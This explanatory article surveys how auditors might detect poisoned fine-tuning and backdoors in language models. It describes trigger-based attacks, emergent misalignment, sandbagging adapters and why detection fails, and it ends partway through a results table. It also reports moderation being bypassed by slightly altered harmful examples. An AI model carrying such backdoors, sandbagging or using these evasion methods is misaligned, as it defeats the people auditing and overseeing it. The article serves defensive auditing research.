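# Detecting Poisoned Fine-Tuning When It Resembles Ordinary Fine-Tuning Inside the Model

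## The auditor's task and the terms it needs

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a language model to a particular job, such as answering customers' questions or writing code. Poisoned fine-tuning is fine-tuning on data to which someone has added examples meant to implant unwanted behaviour. Detecting it afterwards is a form of model auditing, in which the auditor has the finished model and must infer something about how it was made.

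Suppose a company receives a fine-tuned model (the suspect) from a contractor who started from a public model (the base model), which the company can also download. The company has no copy of the training data. It does not know whether the data contained anything bad, what the bad behaviour would be, or what in a prompt would trigger it. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies an auditor in almost exactly this position, who can prompt both models but has no clean fine-tuned model for comparison. The lack of a clean model matters because the contractor was hired to change the base model, so the suspect will differ from it whether or not anybody poisoned the suspect.

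### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its weights, arranged mostly in matrices. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), passes through the matrices layer by layer, and comes out as a probability for every possible next token. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights so that the responses in the new data become more probable. If W₀ is one matrix of the base model and W the same matrix in the suspect, the weight difference is

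ΔW = W − W₀

Anyone who holds both models can compute the weight difference by subtraction, but its size is a problem. Across all the matrices, it has as many entries as the model itself.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes the base weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as the change:

ΔW = BA

In practice, a fixed constant scales the product BA. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, which makes 65,536 numbers to train and store. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the saved file from 350 GB to 35 MB. People share such files, called LoRA adapters, and load them onto a base model they already have. They can also merge an adapter into the model by permanently adding BA to W₀. The merged model looks like any other full set of weights,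 but subtracting the base model's weights still recovers ΔW.

Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations, the vectors of intermediate values that the model computes on the way to an answer, are new for every prompt. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the layers as communicating through a residual stream. For each token there is a running vector, which begins as the token's embedding (its numerical code), and each layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it. After layer L the vector is

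h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_L

where e is the embedding and each o is one layer's contribution. Because h gathers everything the earlier layers have written, it is a convenient place to look. The activation difference compares it across two models, at the same layer and token of the same text:

Δh = h(suspect) − h(base)

Some methods subtract another fine-tuned model instead of the base model. The reference is whatever the auditor compares the suspect with.

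ΔW and Δh are related but not interchangeable. At the first altered matrix, the two models' outputs for the same input vector x differ by exactly ΔW·x. Every later layer then receives an altered input, and the differences compound. A pair of models has one ΔW but a different Δh for each prompt, so a weight change that responds only to a rare phrase may barely affect Δh until a prompt contains that phrase.

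The auditor also has to choose which Δh to take. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages Δh in the middle layer over 10,000 ordinary texts, at each of the first five tokens. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) takes Δh at the last token of 10 to 30 prompts from the model's own subject area. A result for one choice may not hold for the other. Under either choice, benign fine-tuning, which uses unpoisoned data, also changes the activations.

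### Two kinds of poison

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt meets some condition, called the trigger. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) built a training set in which users ask for help with a web application and mention the year. The example answer is secure code if the year is 2024, but if it is 2025 the answer contains a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser. A model that learned this switch would seem like a sound programming assistant to someone who tested it only on 2024 prompts. Most of the GPT models trained this way failed to learn the switch, though GPT-4o mini learned a moderate amount of it from data with 2% poison. A prompt without the trigger is a clean input, and an auditor who does not know the trigger probably has only clean inputs to test with.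 The trigger is hard to guess because it need not be a word. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists triggers that are long text templates, themes and cues that cross from one language to another.

The other kind of poison shifts the model's behaviour broadly, with no trigger. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of ordinary chat examples. On a standard set of 56 questions unrelated to the training data, a judge model rated 28.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" when a narrow fault spreads into generally bad behaviour like this.

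Multiple-choice medical benchmarks did not expose such a model in Epifano's study. Every model scored within one point of the base model on them, while the judged quality of the models' written medical advice ranged over more than fifty points. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports slightly more misalignment after training on subtly wrong answers than after training on cartoonishly wrong ones. Further training alone does not explain the misalignment, since benign versions of the same datasets do not produce comparable misalignment, as *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes from earlier work.

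Some attacks are hard to place in either category. Sun and colleagues poison a single task, so that whenever a user asks for a short verse, for example, the reply contains a name or sentence chosen by the attacker. They distinguish this from a backdoor because no particular words activate it. Li and colleagues call an attack a backdoor if an input condition controls the behaviour, which would make the poisoned verse a backdoor with a very broad trigger. The second classification seems more useful to an auditor because it makes clear that ordinary prompts will miss the behaviour unless they ask for the poisoned task.

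There may also be no attacker. Bowen and colleagues include the case of a company that wants a balanced news editor but carelessly selects training articles that lean to one side. Nobody chose those articles to implant a bias, so this counts as benign fine-tuning with a bad result under the definition above. An auditor who has only the model may be unable to tell it from sabotage.

The contamination rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned:

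r = poisoned examples / all examples

In Epifano's mixture r is 50%. Sun and colleagues add 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 benign ones, which gives an r of 1.0%, 2.9% or 4.8%. For backdoors, a low r does not seem to mean a weak attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the amount of clean data mixed with the poison. Whether the attack worked depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples and little on r. For the broad kind of poison, Epifano found that deleting half of the bad medical advice lowered r from 50% to about 33% but lowered the misaligned share only from 28.5% to 26.3%.

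### Three questions and the access each needs

"Detecting poisoning" can mean finding out whether a model is poisoned, whether a given prompt triggers a hidden behaviour, or which training examples poisoned the model. Papers on all three problems cite one another and report similar-looking scores, but a good solution to one may not help with the others.

To tell the company whether the model is poisoned, the auditor needs the suspect model and, nearly always, something to compare it with. Sun and colleagues need only outputs from both models (next-token probabilities and sampled responses) and a list of 141 candidate tasks that has to include the poisoned one. Parekh's method needs the internal activations of both models. It also compares the suspect's score with that of a benign fine-tune, which the company in the opening case would have to train itself without knowing the contractor's recipe.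 Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, never run the suspect. They compute twenty summary numbers from an adapter's ΔW and pass them to a classifier, but someone must first assemble a labelled collection of benign and poisoned adapters to train that classifier.

Checking whether a particular prompt activates a backdoor is useful to someone who has already decided to use the model or cannot avoid using it. *LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) assumes a trusted base model and a doubtful adapter. It uses the adapter's weights and a small set of clean prompts to record how strongly each part of the adapter normally responds, then rejects any incoming prompt that produces an unusual spike. The reported rejection rate is 98.49% of malicious inputs, but this was measured per prompt on adapters with known backdoors, so it does not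 estimate how many poisoned adapters an auditor would catch. If none of the company's test prompts contained the trigger, it could run the method on all of them and detect nothing. Obidov and Guo point out that a verdict on the whole adapter, by contrast, leaves the owner to discard it or find another way to use it safely.

The company can't trace the damage to particular training examples because it doesn't have the training data. Tracing is still hard with the data. Epifano built a tool to locate the poisoned rows, but it failed on held-out data. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* approaches the same problem through training-data attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each example contributed to a behaviour.

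### How a corrupted update arrives

The route by which poison gets in largely settles which of these questions an auditor can ask.

The simplest route is for the developer to train unknowingly on data that an outsider has tampered with, perhaps by publishing it where the developer was likely to collect it. Souly and colleagues mention hired contractors as another route, and add that researchers have studied the practicality of attacks on fine-tuning data less well than that of attacks through the public web. The developer still has the data and can search it, but a customer who later receives the model usually can't.

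With a third-party adapter, the attacker also does the training. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of community adapters on public hubs and describes users merging and deploying them after little more than a quick sanity check. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker changes only the examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training procedure. An attacker with that control could in principle add a term to the training objective that rewards the adapter for resembling a benign one. A detection method's success against data poisoning is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a hostile adapter.

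A fine-tuning service reverses the roles, because the provider trains the model on data uploaded by the customer, who may be the attacker. The provider holds the base model, the data and the result, so it can ask all three questions. Even so, Bowen and colleagues got past OpenAI's moderation of its fine-tuning service by slightly modifying their harmful examples.

In federated training, many parties train copies of one model on their own private data and send weight updates to a coordinator, who combines them. A dishonest participant can send an update learned from poisoned data or invent one. The coordinator never receives the data but may have many ΔWs to compare, though those from honest participants with unusual data will also look odd.

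### Scoring a detector

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody must choose how high it has to be to raise an alarm. Suppose an auditor tests a detector on ten fine-tuned models whose history is known. The five poisoned models score 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3, and the five benign ones score 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0.

The AUC (AUROC in some papers) is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores above a randomly chosen benign one. Five poisoned and five benign models make 25 pairs. The poisoned models with scores of 9, 8 and 7 are each above all five benign models, the one with 5 is above four, and the one with 3 is above three. The poisoned model scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

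The false-positive rate is the share of benign models that the detector flags, and it depends on the threshold. If the auditor flags every model that scores 5 or more, the detector catches four of the five poisoned models and flags one of the five benign models, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 7 lowers the rate to zero, but the detector then misses two poisoned models. With only five benign models, a measured rate of zero is weak evidence that the true rate is low, because a detector with a true false-positive rate of 45% would still flag none of them about one time in twenty.

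For someone screening a public hub, the false-positive rate may matter more than the AUC. If one adapter in a thousand is poisoned, a detector with a 20% false-positive rate will raise about 200 false alarms per thousand adapters and catch at most one poisoned adapter.

Both figures also depend on which models make up the benign group. If the group were five untouched copies of the base model, an auditor would get an AUC of 1 just by measuring the length of Δh, which is zero for every copy and above zero for almost any fine-tuned model. This would detect fine-tuning in general rather than poisoning. A fairer test uses matched benign controls, which are models trained with the suspect's recipe and prompts but with normal answers in place of the poisoned ones.

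## Why poisoned and ordinary fine-tuning look alike inside the model

A poisoned suspect and its matched benign control differ only in the poisoned answers, so we would expect their activations to be similar. Researchers give several more specific reasons, but they have measured only some of them, and a few of those measurements used only harmless models.

### Dilution

At each training step, the optimiser computes a gradient, which tells it how to adjust the weights so that the errors on the examples shrink. Because the training loss is an average over examples, the gradient is an average too. With a contamination rate of r,

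g = (1 − r)·g_benign + r·g_poisoned

where g_benign and g_poisoned are the average gradients over the benign and the poisoned examples. At an r of 2%, the poisoned examples get 2% of the weight. This is exact for any one setting of the weights, but it does not fix the size of the final effect. Once the model has learned the benign examples, their gradients become small, while poisoned examples that the model still gets wrong keep pulling hard. So 2% of the data can cause more than 2% of the change.

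An example with invented numbers shows how well a modest change can hide. Suppose that benign fine-tuning moves the average activation at some layer by a vector of length 10, and that the poison adds a shift of length 2 at right angles to it. The total shift has length

√(10² + 2²) ≈ 10.2

and its cosine similarity with the benign shift is 10/10.2, or 0.98. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The poisoned shift is a fifth as long as the benign one, yet it lengthens the total by only 2% and turns it by about 11 degrees. Two benign runs with different random seeds could plausibly differ by that much. An auditor who compared only lengths and overall directions would then have nothing to go on. An auditor who somehow knew the poisoned direction would be far better off, because along that direction the poisoned model has moved by 2 and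 the benign model by 0. Sparse autoencoders are one way of searching for such directions.

There is some evidence that real training runs vary enough to affect detection. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained to tell deliberately underperforming models from matched benign controls met the study's accuracy standard on only one of five held-out training runs.

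An attack can also succeed when only a very small share of the training data is poisoned. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in the training data to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough, though 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. In the fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed also stayed about the same as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. If that number were 200, the poisoned examples would be one in six of the smaller training set and about one in 500 of the larger.

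The attack does not fade along with r. Souly and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, since attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. Another possible reason is that benign examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the model's response to it. These experiments measured only behaviour, so the claim that a lower r makes the activations harder to tell apart is still an inference from the arithmetic.

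### Silence on clean prompts

An attacker who wants a backdoor to survive testing has to preserve normal behaviour on clean inputs, and data poisoning seems to do this easily. The poisoned models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent or replaced by a similar-looking phrase. On standard benchmarks, they performed much like models fine-tuned without poison. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) taught code-completion models to suggest insecure settings in chosen places, and the models' overall accuracy stayed very close to that of models trained on clean data.

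Those are measurements of outputs. For activations there is an idealised argument. Suppose the backdoor adds one simple piece to a weight matrix:

ΔW = ΔW_benign + u·vᵀ

For an input x, the extra piece adds the vector u multiplied by the number v·x. If v responds only to a pattern that the trigger creates, v·x is zero on every clean prompt, so the extra piece adds nothing, however long u is. All of the Δh the auditor sees then comes from benign fine-tuning.

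Backdoor training can change a model's activations on clean inputs even when its outputs stay normal, because later layers can ignore or cancel a difference that earlier layers introduced. *ToxScreen* (2026) hypothesizes that ordinary backdoor training shifts these activations as a side effect. Parekh likewise argues that a contamination rate of 1 to 5% changes activations before any harmful behaviour appears in the outputs. It is therefore well established that backdoored models produce normal outputs on clean inputs, but much less certain that their activations are normal too.

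Silence also explains nothing about poison that works without a trigger, which can show itself on ordinary questions.

### High cosine similarity, changed features

Fine-tuned models tend to look much like their base model, whatever they learned. Chopra (2026) measured this in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, separately on four harmless tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (the MultiNLI dataset), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and writing structured calls to software tools. The tool-calling run had only 50 training examples and 13 test examples, while each of the others had 2,000 and 100.

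After every 400 training examples, Chopra ran the test texts through the model and recorded the residual stream at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26. He computed the cosine similarity between these activations and the base model's at each token, then averaged the results. He also passed both sets of activations through sparse autoencoders that Google had trained on the base model, and compared the resulting feature values in the same way. The figures below are from the end of training, with the largest of three feature dictionaries (about 262,000 features).

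| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Activation similarity stayed at 0.96 or above throughout, while the features were less similar, especially in the late layer. (Chopra gives the lowest feature similarity as 0.557 in the results but 0.509 in the introduction.) The same contrast appeared with all three dictionaries.

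The high cosine similarities for activations are less reassuring than they look, because they compare h(suspect) with h(base), and both contain the whole of the base model's activation. If Δh is at right angles to h(base), a cosine of 0.96 still allows Δh to be 29% as long as h(base). Adding a poisoned part a fifth as long as that Δh and at right angles to everything else, as in the dilution example, lowers the cosine from 0.960 to about 0.958, a drop nobody would notice.

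The features react more strongly because an SAE feature stays at zero until the activation passes a threshold. A small shift can therefore switch a feature fully on or off, and only a few features are active at a time. Part of the gap may come from the dictionary, which was trained on the base model and might fit a changed model less well. Chopra argues that any change in the features must come from fine-tuning because the autoencoder is frozen. That seems right, but it does not show that the model's concepts changed as much as the cosine did.

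All four tasks were benign, but training on sentence pairs still produced a feature similarity of 0.56, low enough that an auditor might suspect poisoning. An auditor might also miss a backdoor in a model with an activation similarity of 0.99, because the remaining difference could be large enough to contain one. The study tested one small model, so the exact values may not carry over to others.

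An auditor could first remove the ordinary drift. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes training a copy of a reference model to reproduce the suspect's activations on prompts without the trigger, by minimising the squared distance between the two models' activations summed over all layers. The copy should learn the benign changes, so that it differs greatly from the suspect only where the suspect runs its hidden behaviour. The auditor still needs a prompt that triggers that behaviour. And if *ToxScreen* is right about side effects on clean inputs, the copy would learn those too, and the comparison would no longer show them.

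### Format and style

Fine-tuning usually changes the format and wording of a model's answers as well as their content. Poisoned examples that did not follow the dataset's format would stand out, so a poisoned model and its benign control should both learn that format. If learning the format accounts for most of Δh, then most of Δh will be the same in both models.

Chopra collected Δh from benign models over up to 2,000 tokens, subtracted the average, and computed the directions in which Δh varied most. The leading direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation at layer 7, depending on the task, and 17% to 33% at layer 22. Any comparison that gives more weight to directions with more variation will therefore mostly compare this one shared kind of change, at least in the early layers.

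To interpret the directions, Chopra shifted base-model activations slightly along the most disruptive ones and recorded which SAE features switched on or off. A language model then sorted those features into categories based on their written descriptions. At layer 7, features for conversational manner and text structure made up 60% of the switched features after training on sentence inference, but only 10% after training on mathematics or tool calling. If code syntax is also counted as format, the share at layer 22 is between 50% and 60% for all four tasks.

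These percentages are fragile because Chopra took the ten most affected features for each direction, so a whole category may rest on one or two features. Many of the switched features also had nothing to do with format or the task, including half of those at layer 7 after mathematics training. Format seems to be a large part of what benign fine-tuning changes inside this model, though it does not dominate everywhere. The claim that poisoned fine-tuning changes format to the same degree is an inference from how people build poisoned datasets.

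The same confusion arises in outputs. Sun and colleagues compare words that the suspect model uses unusually often with words from the base model. This method can flag words that the suspect model picked up from benign training. Without information about the training tasks, the method can't distinguish those words from planted content.

### Safety changes without poison

Benign fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so an auditor can't avoid the problem of style by looking only at safety. Qi, Zeng and colleagues, whom Souly and colleagues cite, make this point about safety in the title of a 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* A model may seem suspicious if it refuses fewer harmful requests than its base model, or if its activations have moved in some direction associated with refusal. But the company in the opening case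 could receive a less cautious model from an honest contractor.

Chopra's more recent results hint at the same difficulty inside the model. Training on sentence inference, which has no obvious connection with safety, switched one safety feature out of ten at layer 7 and one out of ten at layer 22. Training the model to refuse harmful requests switched two safety features out of thirty at layer 7 and none out of ten at layer 22. An auditor who counted safety features at layer 22 would have picked the wrong model as the one with safety-related training. The counts are small, and Chopra did not test whether refusals became weaker, so these results are only a reason to distrust the labels.

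Fine-tuning that deliberately attacks a model's refusals can leave much of its internal distinction between harmful and harmless prompts in place. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), researchers trained a linear probe to separate the two kinds of prompt using an intact model's activations, then applied the unchanged probe to models whose safety training they had damaged with a small number of fine-tuning examples. Across 72 test conditions on six models, the probe's AUC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, and it beat a classifier that used only the words of the prompts in 67 of the 72 conditions. Models that had never received safety training separated the prompts almost as well as their safety-trained versions, which suggests that the distinction comes from pretraining and that the attack had little effect on it.

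The probe usually still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but with its original threshold, accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of the 72 conditions. The activations had evidently shifted relative to the threshold. This shift might be a sign of damage, but it was measured in attacked models. To use it to judge a suspect model, an auditor would need to know how far benign fine-tuning shifts activations relative to the same threshold.

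### Detectors that look for a separate group

Older methods of finding backdoors rely on latent separability, the optimistic assumption that poisoned examples form their own group in activation space, even when the attacker has given them the same label as some clean examples. The methods look for that group in the training data.

Activation clustering, as Schuster and colleagues implemented it, works as follows:

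1. Run each training example through the trained model and keep the last hidden activation.
2. Reduce these activations to ten components, using a technique that looks for statistically independent sources of variation.
3. Split the examples into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns every point to the nearer of two centres and keeps adjusting the centres.
4. Declare one of the clusters poisoned.

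The last step needs extra knowledge. Schuster and colleagues say that the defender needs examples already known to be poisoned. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for image classifiers that clusters each labelled class separately. It selects the class that splits most cleanly in two and flags the smaller cluster as poisoned, assuming that the attacker cannot have poisoned more than half of the data.

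Spectral signatures use a single direction instead of clusters. The defender stacks the activations of all the examples as rows of a matrix and subtracts the average row from each. The defender finds the matrix's top singular vector, the direction in which the examples vary most, and scores each example by how strongly it lines up with that direction. The defender flags examples that score above some threshold. Schuster and colleagues point out that setting this threshold also requires poisoned examples.

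The method works if the gap between poisoned and clean examples creates the top direction. When a share r of the examples sits at a distance d from the rest, the gap adds r(1 − r)d² to the variance along the line between the two groups. If r is 1%, d has to be about ten standard deviations for the added variance to equal the ordinary variance. This condition can be easier to meet in attacks on image classifiers, because all the poison carries one label and r within that class is much higher. A language model's training data usually has no such classes to search one at a time.

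Schuster and colleagues tested spectral signatures and activation clustering on their poisoned code-completion models, and they favored the defender by providing examples from the attacker's own poisoning set. On a model based on GPT-2 that had learned to suggest a weak encryption mode in all files, spectral signatures flagged 80.0% of the poisoned examples and 83.2% of the clean ones, which is no better than flagging at random. Activation clustering on the same model flagged 86.0% of the poisoned examples and 81.0% of the clean ones. The best result came from an older recurrent network with a different attack. Spectral signatures caught every poisoned example there, but removing everything they flagged would also have discarded 17.8% of the clean examples.

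Li, Pang and colleagues compared ordinary supervised image classifiers with contrastive learning, in which a model learns without labels by giving similar activations to altered copies of the same picture. Poisoned images and clean images of the target class formed separate clusters in the supervised models but overlapped heavily in the contrastive ones. To measure the overlap, they took clean images of the target class and counted how many of their nearest neighbours in activation space were poisoned. For one contrastive method on a dataset with 100 classes, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned, roughly as many as belonged to the target class. Activation clustering then failed to find the poisoned class, because other classes split more cleanly into two clusters.

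Their explanation is that a supervised model can learn the trigger from the poisoned images while ignoring what else they show. A contrastive attack succeeds only if the model connects the trigger to the content of the picture, so the two become entangled. It is unclear which case fine-tuning a language model resembles, because it trains on target answers, like supervised learning, but the model also has to process the rest of a poisoned prompt to answer it. The poor results on code completion suggest that separation is unreliable.

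Both methods also need the training data, poisoned examples included, so the company in the opening case could not run either of them.

### Limits in principle

Any method might run into these failures, not just crude ones. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature. They support this claim with an argument and demonstrations on images, but do not prove a formal impossibility theorem.

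Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A classifier trained on the result tended to label a picture "cat" whenever someone added a hat to it. Each altered training picture was a plausible cat in a hat with the correct label, so a detector that flags the hats as a trigger would also have to flag any other unusual object that appears mostly with one class. The same researchers also showed that adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet classifier, trained on unaltered data, label it "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) likewise reports trigger patterns in downloaded image models that had been trained on clean data by standard methods.

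A company might ask for a fine-tuned model that switches to a formal tone whenever a message mentions a legal claim. This has the same structure as a backdoor, because a condition in the prompt controls a behaviour. A backdoor differs in that the customer did not ask for it and would not want it, and the model's activations need not reflect that difference.

The argument still allows for defences that rely on assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues list the assumptions that existing defences make: that poisoned examples separate in activation space, that triggers have a certain size or shape, that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean data, or that the useful natural features appear in more examples than the attacker can alter. An attack that violates a defence's assumption escapes that defence, and they cite attackers who deliberately removed the separation in activation space.

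They then propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a given feature when exactly k training examples contain that feature. The strength of the feature at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the effect of adding one more such example. A trigger that works after a handful of poisoned examples has to be strong in this sense. If some natural feature is stronger still, that feature would make a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a defence should prefer to flag the weaker one. Under this assumption they prove guarantees for an algorithm that finds the poisoned examples. Estimating strength is expensive, though. For an illustration with small images they trained 100,000 models on random halves of one poisoned dataset. The procedure also needs the dataset.

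Despite this argument, an auditor can still compare the suspect model with the base model. If the auditor finds a condition that changes the suspect model's behaviour, a person can judge whether that behaviour is harmful.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker who trains a classifier and hands it over can plant an undetectable backdoor. "Undetectable" means that no algorithm running in a reasonable (polynomial) time can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. The paper proves this for two kinds of access to the classifier.

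If the defender can only query the model, an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier. The construction uses digital signatures, which computers also use to confirm who issued a piece of software. The attacker slightly alters an input so that it carries a valid signature, which makes the backdoored classifier change its output. Without the secret key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures. It doesn't cover a defender who has the weights and could try to examine the part of the model that checks signatures.

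The results for a defender with full access are stronger but much narrower. They apply to random Fourier features, a method that trains a simple classifier on top of randomly chosen wave functions, and to networks with a single hidden layer of standard units. The attacker runs the training algorithm correctly on the given data and tampers only with its random numbers. A defender who has the weights and all the training data still cannot detect the backdoor, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Even a perfect set of matched benign controls would not help, because the theorem compares the backdoored model with exactly such controls.

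Neither result shows that poisoned fine-tuning of a large language model is undetectable. The full-access proofs do not cover transformers, and they assume an attacker who controls the randomness of training, which someone who only adds examples to a dataset does not. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably not be undetectable by their definition, and cite spectral methods as the reason. The measurements on code-completion models suggest that this reason is weaker for language models, but one method's failure to find a backdoor does not prove that no efficient method exists.

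The theorems are more worrying when the contractor is untrusted, and Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defences that do not depend on detection. A contractor could prove that the training ran correctly, with random numbers from a trusted source. This suits a customer who is only renting computing power, but is much harder to arrange when the contractor also supplies the expertise and chooses the training method. The customer could instead add random noise to every input, which can disable a backdoor if the customer knows roughly how large a change activates it. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the signature-based backdoors can survive further training, but leave open whether the ones that resist full inspection can.

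Data poisoning may be easier to repair than to find. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) found that using fewer poisoned examples made a backdoor in an image classifier harder to detect but easier to remove. Their repair method worked on every data-poisoning attack they tested and reduced accuracy by at most 2%. It required trusted images equal to 1% of the training set for small images and 2.5% for ImageNet. Attackers who could edit the model's weights directly avoided much of this trade-off, which is one more reason to treat a contractor or an unknown adapter as a greater risk than a contaminated dataset.

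## Testing whether a probe detects poison or only fine-tuning

In the dilution example, the poisoned model and its benign control had almost the same overall shift, but an auditor who knew the poisoned direction could easily have told them apart. A probe can find such a direction from labelled examples. The source of the negative examples largely determines whether the probe finds the poison or something else.

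### Training a probe

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each entry of an activation h by a learned weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a vector as long as h, b is a single number, and σ squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. The auditor trains the probe as follows:

1. Run a set of prompts through models whose history the auditor knows, and save an activation for each prompt.
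2. Label each activation 1 (positive) or 0 (negative).
3. Adjust w and b to lower the average penalty, which is −log p for a positive and −log(1 − p) for a negative.
4. Flag any new activation whose p exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

An auditor who has one poisoned model and its base model might train a probe by labeling all activations from the poisoned model 1 and all activations from the base model 0. Only the poisoned model has been fine-tuned, so "poisoned" and "fine-tuned" are the same label in this data. The probe's regression will use whatever separates the two sets of activations, and any kind of fine-tuning would separate them.

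The invented numbers from the dilution example, a benign shift of 10 and a poisoned shift of 2 at right angles to it, show how badly this can go. Suppose the probe scores activations by their position along the line from the base model's average to the poisoned model's. The base model sits at 0, the poisoned model at 10.2 and a matched benign control at 9.8. A threshold halfway along the line would flag the control almost as confidently as the poisoned model. If the negatives came from the matched control instead, the probe could use the direction of the poison itself, where the control sits at 0 and the poisoned model at 2. (A real logistic regression need not pick exactly these lines, but its labels push it towards them.)

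Testing on held-out prompts would not expose the mistake, because their labels have the same fault. The auditor has to test the probe on a benign fine-tuned model.

### The benign-adapter experiment

Soopal and colleagues ran that test on models they had trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on an evaluation. They fine-tuned LoRA adapters for Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, on 800 examples. Of these, 200 (a 25% contamination rate) paired a school mathematics problem with a wrong answer and included a marker in the prompt indicating an external audit. The same 200 problems also appeared without the marker and with correct answers. The remaining 400 examples were multiple-choice questions with correct answers, half of them with the marker. In the adapter used for the main probe tests, the marker cut accuracy on mathematics problems from 50.5% to 2.0%.

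The benign adapters followed three recipes. The first used the sandbagging adapter's own training prompts with every answer correct, which makes it a matched control. The second used a different benign mixture. With the third, the audit marker changed only the format of the output, and accuracy moved by at most 3 points.

The probe was a logistic regression on activations from five layers spread through the model, averaged over tokens and concatenated. When trained with negatives from the base model, it separated an unseen sandbagging adapter from the base model with an AUC of 1.000 on three fresh samples of 200 questions. But it also separated two benign adapters from the base model with an AUC of 0.999975, and it flagged 99.0% of one adapter's examples and 99.5% of the other's.

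Eight more sandbagging adapters, built on models from four families, support the same conclusion. Under the system prompt that Soopal and colleagues used for scoring, the marker changed these adapters' accuracy by only −10.0 to +4.5 points, so the planted behaviour was dormant. Probes with base-model negatives still gave each adapter an average probability of at least 0.979. Benign adapters also set off this kind of probe, so these high scores don't show that it detects dormant behaviour.

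Soopal and colleagues cite an earlier study with the same ambiguity. Agarwal and Agarwal (2026) found a weak signal in a fine-tuned sandbagging model, but they had no matched honest model, so they could not tell whether the signal came from the sandbagging or the fine-tuning.

### Matched controls and new training runs

Soopal and colleagues then trained probes whose negative examples came from a matched benign control. Each pair consists of a sandbagging adapter and a benign adapter trained from the same seed, the random number that starts a training run.

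| Benign models in the probe's training | Models in the test | AUC | Benign examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matched control | The same pair | 1.000 | 0–1.5% |
| One matched control | Same sandbagging adapter, unfamiliar benign recipe | 1.000 | 25.5% |
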